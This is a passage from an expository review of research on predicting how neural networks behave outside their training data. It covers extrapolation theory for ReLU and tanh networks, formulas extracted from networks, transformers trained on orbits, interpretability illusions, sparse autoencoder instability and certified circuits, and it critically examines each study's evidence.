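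In every case where extrapolation worked well, the solution is also a fixed shape multiplied by a factor that shrinks over time, which may simply be easy to extrapolate. A wave that travels without changing shape would distinguish the two explanations, because its shares stay constant while its position changes. None of the tested equations has such a solution.

The account is also hard to use in practice, because it requires the spectrum of the true solution at later times, and anyone who has that solution doesn't need the network. A simpler check is to compute the equation's imbalance, |∂ũ/∂t + N(ũ)|, at later times, which requires only the network and the equation. In the run on Burgers' equation, the average imbalance rose from 0.008 to 1.2. Neither this check, which uses the network's outputs, nor the spectral account, which describes the solution, examines how the network computes its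 answer.

The same paper reports that transfer learning reduced error by up to 82%. Fesser and colleagues first trained a network on Burgers' equation with three viscosities, then froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer for a fourth viscosity. The 82% comes from networks whose first round of training covered times up to 1, so their hidden layers had already learned from the later period. When the first round covered times only up to 0.5, the error fell by 51%, which is the fairer figure for extrapolation. The transferred networks also fitted the training range less well. The method doesn't use spectra, so its success doesn't test the spectral account.

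In *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025) retrain a physics-informed neural network on a small number of carefully chosen points in a wider domain. They report average reductions of 40% in relative error and 50% in absolute error. Some of that gain probably comes from applying the equation in regions where the original training did not.

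*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) studies neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another. It starts from the idea that an operator fails when most of a new input's energy is in frequencies that the training data barely constrained. This approach could predict failures in advance because the spectrum of an input, unlike that of a future solution, is available before the correct answer is known.

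### Straight lines far from the data

A network's behavior outside its training range also depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. Physics-informed networks often use tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that the output of a tanh network with a single input approaches a constant far outside the training range. For large |z|, tanh z differs from ±1 by at most 2e^(−2|z|), so the output of every first-layer unit approaches a constant, and so do the inputs to later layers. This result concerns times far beyond the training range, so it may not matter in a test that ends at t = 1.

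Many other networks use ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). A ReLU unit is therefore zero on one side of some point and a straight line on the other, and a network of them computes a chain of straight pieces. Beyond the last joint it must be straight, but that could be a long way out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed how quickly training makes it so. For a network with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width, they proved that along any direction v from the origin

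f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h as t grows,

where β_v is a constant slope, and that the gap from this slope shrinks roughly as 1/t. They also trained finite networks with more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings and fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the training range. More than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99.

If such a network is trained on y = x² between −1 and 1, the theorem implies that its predictions approach a straight line as x increases. A line cannot follow a parabola, so the network must be wrong almost everywhere far to the right of the training data. But the theorem doesn't give the line's slope or height. It also doesn't guarantee that the predictions are close to the line by x = 10, since the speed of convergence depends on the data. It doesn't even rule out a correct prediction at x = 10, because a line from (1, 1) with a slope of 11 passes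 through (10, 100).

In *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, Hanin (2021) proved that networks with one input and one hidden layer extend the line through the last two data points if they fit every point exactly with the smallest possible weights. If those two points are (0.9, 0.81) and (1, 1), the slope is 1.9 and the prediction at x = 10 is 1 + 9 × 1.9 = 18.1. He left open whether ordinary training finds such a network.

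| Network trained on x² from −1 to 1 | What the theory implies at x = 10 |
|---|---|
| Very wide ReLU network | Near a straight line, if 10 is far enough out |
| Smallest-weight ReLU network, data every 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Smallest-weight ReLU network, data every 0.1 | 18.1 |
| Smallest-weight ReLU network, very dense data | About 19 |
| Very wide ReLU network with layer normalisation | Some value within a fixed limit |
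| tanh network | Near a constant, if 10 is far enough out |

More data barely helps here. It brings the forecast closer to 19, the value reached by extending the curve's tangent at x = 1, but the forecast never gets near 100.

Layer normalisation, in the fifth row, is a common step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step anywhere in a very wide ReLU network keeps the network's average output bounded for every input. In the paper's tests on a quadratic and two other functions, the outputs of ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

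These forecasts are based on the network's design and training, without inspecting its trained weights. For an ordinary ReLU network, a behavioural baseline does about as well. It runs the network at 0.99 and 1 and extends the line through the two outputs. The same method would give a bad forecast for a network with layer normalisation, so the forecaster has to know which kind of network it is.

The shape of a single component can also be a poor guide to how a whole network extrapolates. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, report that a GELU network grew on both sides, even though GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other. This is less surprising given that a network can contain units facing in both directions. ReLU networks also do not always extrapolate linearly. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic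 Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds quadratic behaviour at unfamiliar points close to the origin.

### Making the remaining problem linear

Xu and colleagues also proved that a very wide network learns a linear function everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin. This suggests building the nonlinear part of a problem into the inputs or the design, so that the network only has to learn the linear part.

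They tried this on objects that attract one another by gravity, using a graph neural network. In this design, each object is a node, a small network computes a message for every pair of nodes, and each node adds up the messages it receives. Given masses and positions, it extrapolated badly to new masses and distances. The researchers then supplied, for each pair, the quantity

m_v (x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|³,

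which is the pull of object v on object u, up to a constant. This adds no information, but the network now only has to add and scale, and it extrapolated better. The rescaled climate inputs of the previous section work in a similar way.

The theory also predicts that a network trained to find the largest number of links at any node in a graph will extrapolate if it takes a maximum over nodes and its training graphs vary enough in their largest and smallest numbers of links. Rings and graphs in which every node has four links don't meet this condition. As predicted, networks trained on these graphs had larger errors on new graphs than networks trained on random trees.

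### A formula that outlived its network

Xu and colleagues put a known formula into a network. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, took formulas out of one:

1. Train a graph neural network with a penalty that pushes most parts of each message to zero.
2. Record the remaining parts of the messages, along with the inputs that produced them.
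3. Use symbolic regression, a computer search for short formulas that fit, to describe each internal function.
4. Put the formulas in place of the network's parts and refit their constants to the original data.

For objects that attract each other with a 1/r² force, the true forces explained 99% of the variation in the messages when the researchers used the penalty, and less than 1% without it. From such messages they recovered several known force laws, though the search did not always succeed.

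They then applied the method to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, using the halo's mass and the masses and positions of its neighbours. The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. To test extrapolation, the researchers removed the 20% of halos with the densest surroundings, trained a network on the rest, and extracted a formula from it. The formula had the same form as the one they had found with all the data.

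| | Average error on training halos | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network's error more than doubled on the densest halos, while the formula's rose by only a tenth. The formula is therefore a better account of dark matter on these halos, but it fails to describe the network there, which is where someone would want to forecast the network's behavior. Anyone who took the formula as a description of the network's computation would have expected an error of about 0.09, but the network's actual error was 0.142.

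Two steps in the method make such a gap likely. The search favours short formulas, which discards details of the network that don't fit a simple law. Refitting the constants to the data then moves the formula towards the simulated halos and away from the network. The network was more accurate than the formula on the training halos, so a researcher could have noticed before the test that the formula was an imperfect copy. The evidence covers one dataset and one kind of shift. Cranmer and colleagues also don't report how a simpler baseline, such as the hand-made formula they used for comparison on the full data, performs on the densest halos.

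Rocha and colleagues argue for a much stronger conclusion, that a model is right outside its training data only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that produced the data. They mean this as a claim about exact answers, and read that way it fits the x² example. It is less useful for forecasting how large an error will be. The halo formula, for example, is only approximate but stayed fairly accurate on denser halos.

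### A model of orbits without a law of force

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a force. Both accounts can predict where a planet will be next, so good predictions don't show which one a network resembles. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

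Newtonian mechanics describes a system by its state, which consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To test the model on new tasks, the researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of that state, and trained the model a little further on each. If the model organised orbits by state, it should extend these functions in similar ways for systems in similar states. It often did not, and it often treated systems in very different states alike.

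In a more direct test, the researchers trained the model further on 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression to summarise its predictions as a formula. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, symbolic regression found the correct law every time.

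Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relies on separate rules of thumb for different tasks. The odd formulas are weaker evidence for this than the poor predictions, because a search for formulas always returns something. Five strange results may only mean that no short formula fits the model's answers. The further training also changes the model, so these tests measure its behaviour on new tasks and are little evidence of how the original would predict an unusual orbit. Still, anyone who had assumed from the near-perfect orbit predictions that the model had learned Newtonian mechanics would have made a wrong forecast.

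The same paper includes a similar result for Othello. When the researchers trained a model of the game to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The model seemed to have kept as much of the board as its original task required. This is consistent with the earlier experiment in which editing a board representation changed the predicted moves, since editing a partial representation could also change them.

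### Getting Newton's law by changing the design

Models with a different design can lead to Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law from a modified graph neural network trained on orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked how little one has to change in an ordinary transformer for it to learn the law.

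Liu and colleagues' first change was to give the model coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own unrelated starting vector, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that it had learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 between the true coordinates and the best linear prediction from the vectors. A model that can't measure distance accurately will struggle with a law that depends on it. With plain numbers, small errors built up from step to step, and the model could predict that a planet ends up in the sun, so their second change was to add noise to past positions during training.

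The third change was to limit how many past positions the model receives. In Newtonian mechanics two are enough, because for a short time step Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a, the acceleration, depends only on the current position. The researchers trained probes to read forces and the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's activations.

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
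|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The model resembles a Newtonian one when it is given two positions and a Keplerian one when it is given 100. The two-position result is partly built into the setup, because the equation above shows that a network can predict accurately from two positions only by working out the acceleration or something equivalent. The simulations also used a single sun of fixed mass, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass, a dependence that Vafa and colleagues' formulas had to include.

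The Kepler-like model predicted familiar orbits better because 100 positions average out noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newton-like model would do better on situations unlike the training data, but they did not test this. They used probes without interventions, so they also haven't shown that either model relies on the quantities that can be decoded from it.

The two accounts lead to different forecasts. Suppose a spacecraft fires its engine halfway through the recorded positions. A model that fits one ellipse to all 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one, while a model that uses only the last two should predict accurately again within a couple of steps. But even the Newton-like model was trained only on orbits within 3.6 units of the sun. A probe of the network that reads the force accurately in that range can't show whether the network's force keeps falling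 as 1/r² farther out, reaching the true value of 0.01 at 10 units, or continues in a straight line, as the output of the network trained on x² did.

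## Explanations that hold on familiar data and break on new data

A probe that reads a force accurately near the sun may misread it farther out, and other explanations can fail in the same way. Researchers can check for this by using an explanation to predict the network's outputs on shifted data and counting how often the predictions match. A good explanation predicts the network's answer whether or not that answer is correct.

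### Stand-ins for a bracket model

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to small transformers that complete strings of brackets. There are 20 types of bracket, and the model must close each one with the matching type. The training strings nest brackets at most 10 deep. The model has two layers with one attention head each. Roughly, the first layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

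In the second head, each position has a query, which describes what it is looking for, and a key, which describes what it offers. Attention goes mostly to the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways, each time putting the simplified head back into the model to make a stand-in:

- They kept only the few directions along which keys and queries varied most in 1,000 training strings.
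- They sorted the keys and queries from those strings into groups, and replaced each one with the centre of its nearest group.
- They gave all the attention to the best-matching position, which is called one-hot attention and requires no sample of strings.

A stand-in that kept only four of the original 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the model on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the stand-in often disagreed with the model, which was still almost perfect, so anyone relying on the stand-in would have predicted failures that never happened. On strings nested more deeply than in training, the model was right about 75% of the time. A stand-in with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the model still performed adequately.

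One-hot attention erred in the other direction, overestimating how well the model generalises. It matched the model except on the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the model often gave the right bracket the most attention but also gave too much to others, and one-hot attention removes that excess.

A simplification can preserve nearly all the variation in a model's keys and still lose information the model needs. Suppose each key holds two numbers, one that is 5 at even depths and −5 at odd depths, and another equal to a tenth of the depth. Over depths 1 to 10, the first number accounts for 99.7% of the variation, but without the second, a bracket at depth 2 has the same key as one at depth 4. This does no harm in a short string with only one plausible candidate, but a long string may have several. Friedman and colleagues similarly found that their simplified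 keys captured the parity of a depth (whether it was odd or even) better than the depth itself.

The comparison between old and new patterns does not cleanly test distribution shift, though. The strings with old patterns had at most 30 symbols, far fewer than typical training strings, which made that test too easy. Almost any fresh string from the training generator has a new pattern, and results on these strings were nearly identical to those on long strings with new patterns. The stand-in therefore failed on data that would normally count as in distribution. Only the deeper strings lay outside the training range.

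The researchers also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower in the new languages than in Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. With one head simplified, agreement on these names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in a new language. This head seems to be part of the mechanism that continues the sequence A B C A B with C.

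Deeper nesting in Java caused no such gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that code written by people contains other cues about which bracket comes next, so a damaged head matters less. So whether a given kind of shift breaks a stand-in can depend on the task.

### One neuron with several meanings

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe how a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can seem to encode a single, simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex.

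"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the different patterns a neuron seems to encode in different text collections to the geometry of BERT's internal space and to each collection's narrow coverage of possible sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is x + y, where x is how much a sentence concerns sport and y is how formal it is. In a news archive where x ranges from 0 to 9 and y is always about 2, the sentences that activate the neuron most are all about sport. In court records where y ranges from 0 to 9 and x is always about 0, they are all formal. Someone who had seen only the news archive would label the neuron "sport" and wrongly expect it to have low activation on all the court records.

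Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for combinations of neurons, so labels for directions in activation space are also at risk. Friedman and colleagues mention a parallel in neuroscience. Some cells in the retina respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Early experiments could not have revealed this because they used simple bars and grids.

Intervening on a direction is a stronger test than reading examples, but it can also mislead. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping part of an activation between two inputs can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, (u, v), and later layers use only v, which is zero on every familiar input. One input gives (0, 0) and another gives (1, 0). If a researcher replaces the first activation's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the second's,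 the first activation becomes (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because v is no longer zero, but the researcher may conclude that the model uses u and wrongly predict that the output will follow u on new data.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The dispute is relevant to the search method Huang and colleagues used to find causal variables, although those variables also passed a test on shifted prompts.

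### Features that depend on the seed and the data

A sparse autoencoder finds features without a person choosing what to look for, so its features might seem safer than hand-made labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that writes it back both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart.

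By this measure, two autoencoders for a Pythia model with 160 million weights shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear, accurate labels, so a clear label doesn't indicate that another run would find the same feature. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent across runs.

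*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that unstable features rarely reappear under a new seed, but the subspace they span together does reappear. A forecast about that subspace could therefore be right even if a forecast about an individual feature was wrong.

Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues both cite Paulo and Belrose as evidence that features depend on the training data, but Paulo and Belrose kept the data fixed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, comparing autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of features closely matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet even the smallest training set gave reconstructions only modestly worse than the reference's, so an autoencoder can pass the usual test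 of quality with a largely different set of features.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two autoencoders on the activations of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using 400 million tokens each. One used mostly web text and the other used conversations. Their target was the "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

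The web-text autoencoder needed more than 32 features to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the conversation autoencoder did. This difference was hard to predict from general scores. On conversations, the web-text autoencoder still explained 75% of the variation in activations, compared with 81% for the conversation autoencoder. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are so rare in web text that an autoencoder with about 33,000 features doesn't learn one for them.

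The comparison used only one autoencoder of each kind, so chance differences between seeds could account for some of the gap. But a second pair, trained on the version of Qwen from before its chat training, showed the same pattern. An autoencoder trained on that earlier model using conversations recovered the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model using web text.

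### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A missing feature is most dangerous when nobody knows to look for it. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether common explanation methods can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. They trained models on images with artificial cues added and confirmed that the models relied on those cues. They then applied methods that highlight important parts of an image, methods that measure the influence of named concepts, and methods that list the training images that most affected an answer.

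The methods were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Blur has no outline for a heatmap to pick out, and a concept method tests for blur only if someone thinks to supply it as a concept. A list of influential images helps only if the user notices what they have in common. Heatmaps also appeared to show reliance on a cue that the model didn't use.

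These methods mostly don't trace a network's internal steps, so the result doesn't apply directly to circuits. But circuit methods have a related weakness, because they start from examples that someone chose.

### Keeping only the stable parts of a circuit

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to make circuits less dependent on those examples. An ordinary method might find the circuit for "African crocodile" by scoring every component on 50 crocodile photographs and keeping the highest scorers. Replacing a few photographs can change the result. Their procedure works with any such method:

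1. Delete each photograph with probability p, and find a circuit using the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
3. Keep a component if it clearly belongs to more than a share τ of the circuits, and reject it if it is clearly absent from more than that share. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

Setting τ to 0.95 keeps a neuron for teeth that appears in 990 of the 1,000 circuits and drops a neuron for birds that appears in 600.

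The guarantee, which holds with 99.9% confidence, is that every decision to keep or reject a component would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r photographs, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

The main image tests used p = 0.6, which gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so r is 1 and the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 photographs. For language tasks, r reached 59 with 100 prompts, but p was 0.99, so each run used one prompt on average. A large r doesn't by itself make a circuit a good explanation, because a method that ignored its data would be perfectly stable.

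None of this guarantees anything about new kinds of photograph. For those, the evidence comes from experiments that measured how accurately each circuit labels images of its own class when the rest of the network is switched off. The table gives results for ResNet-101, an image network.

| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
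| Blurred images | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The advertised gain of "up to 56%" is the relative rise from 60% to 94% in the last row. Gains on a vision transformer were only about two percentage points.

These scores measure how often a circuit is right, not how often it agrees with the network. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the whole network was right 7% of the time, so predicting its accuracy from the certified circuits would have overestimated it by 87 percentage points. The name-task circuit was misleading in the same way, because it succeeded on sentences where the whole model did poorly. The measure also uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

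In another, more relevant test, Anani and colleagues searched for each circuit again using shifted photographs. The certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than ordinary circuits did, which suggests that the procedure finds components the network uses across several kinds of image.

Whether the procedure removes the right components depends on the purpose. For "digital watch", the neurons it left out responded mostly to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues regard as spurious cues. But if the network relies on wrists, it might miss a watch lying on a table, and predicting that failure requires including those neurons. A shortcut present in every discovery photograph would also be present in every random subset, so the procedure would probably keep it, and the certificate can't distinguish such a shortcut from the concept itself.

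### Why the explanations failed

The failures have four main causes, which call for different checks.

| Cause | Example | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation leaves something out | One-hot attention on deeply nested brackets | Compare it with the model's errors as well as its successes |
| A component changes role | Attention heads that switch from matching signs to favouring violations | Record the component's activity on the new inputs |
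| A backup takes over, or stops doing so | Bracket networks that depend on attention patterns only on shifted strings | Remove components in groups |
| The tool fits one dataset | The refusal direction in a web-text autoencoder | Refit the tool on different data |

The evidence for backups is the weakest, because nobody has found any in the bracket networks. Changes of role can be observed directly, but 77% of the heads that tracked nesting violations on familiar strings still did so on shifted ones.

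One failure can also have two causes. Friedman and colleagues chose their directions using only strings of familiar depths, so adding deeper strings to the sample might have made the simplified model more faithful. But a feature the model needs may vary so little, even in the new data, that the simplification still discards it. Refitting would not help then, and the explanation would have to keep features based on how much they affect the output, not how much they vary.

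Refitting also requires shifted inputs. To forecast the model's behaviour without them, Friedman and colleagues would have needed to know where the model's keys and queries would lie for depths beyond 10. They acknowledge that they had no precise prediction because they had not worked out how the lower layers compute depth.
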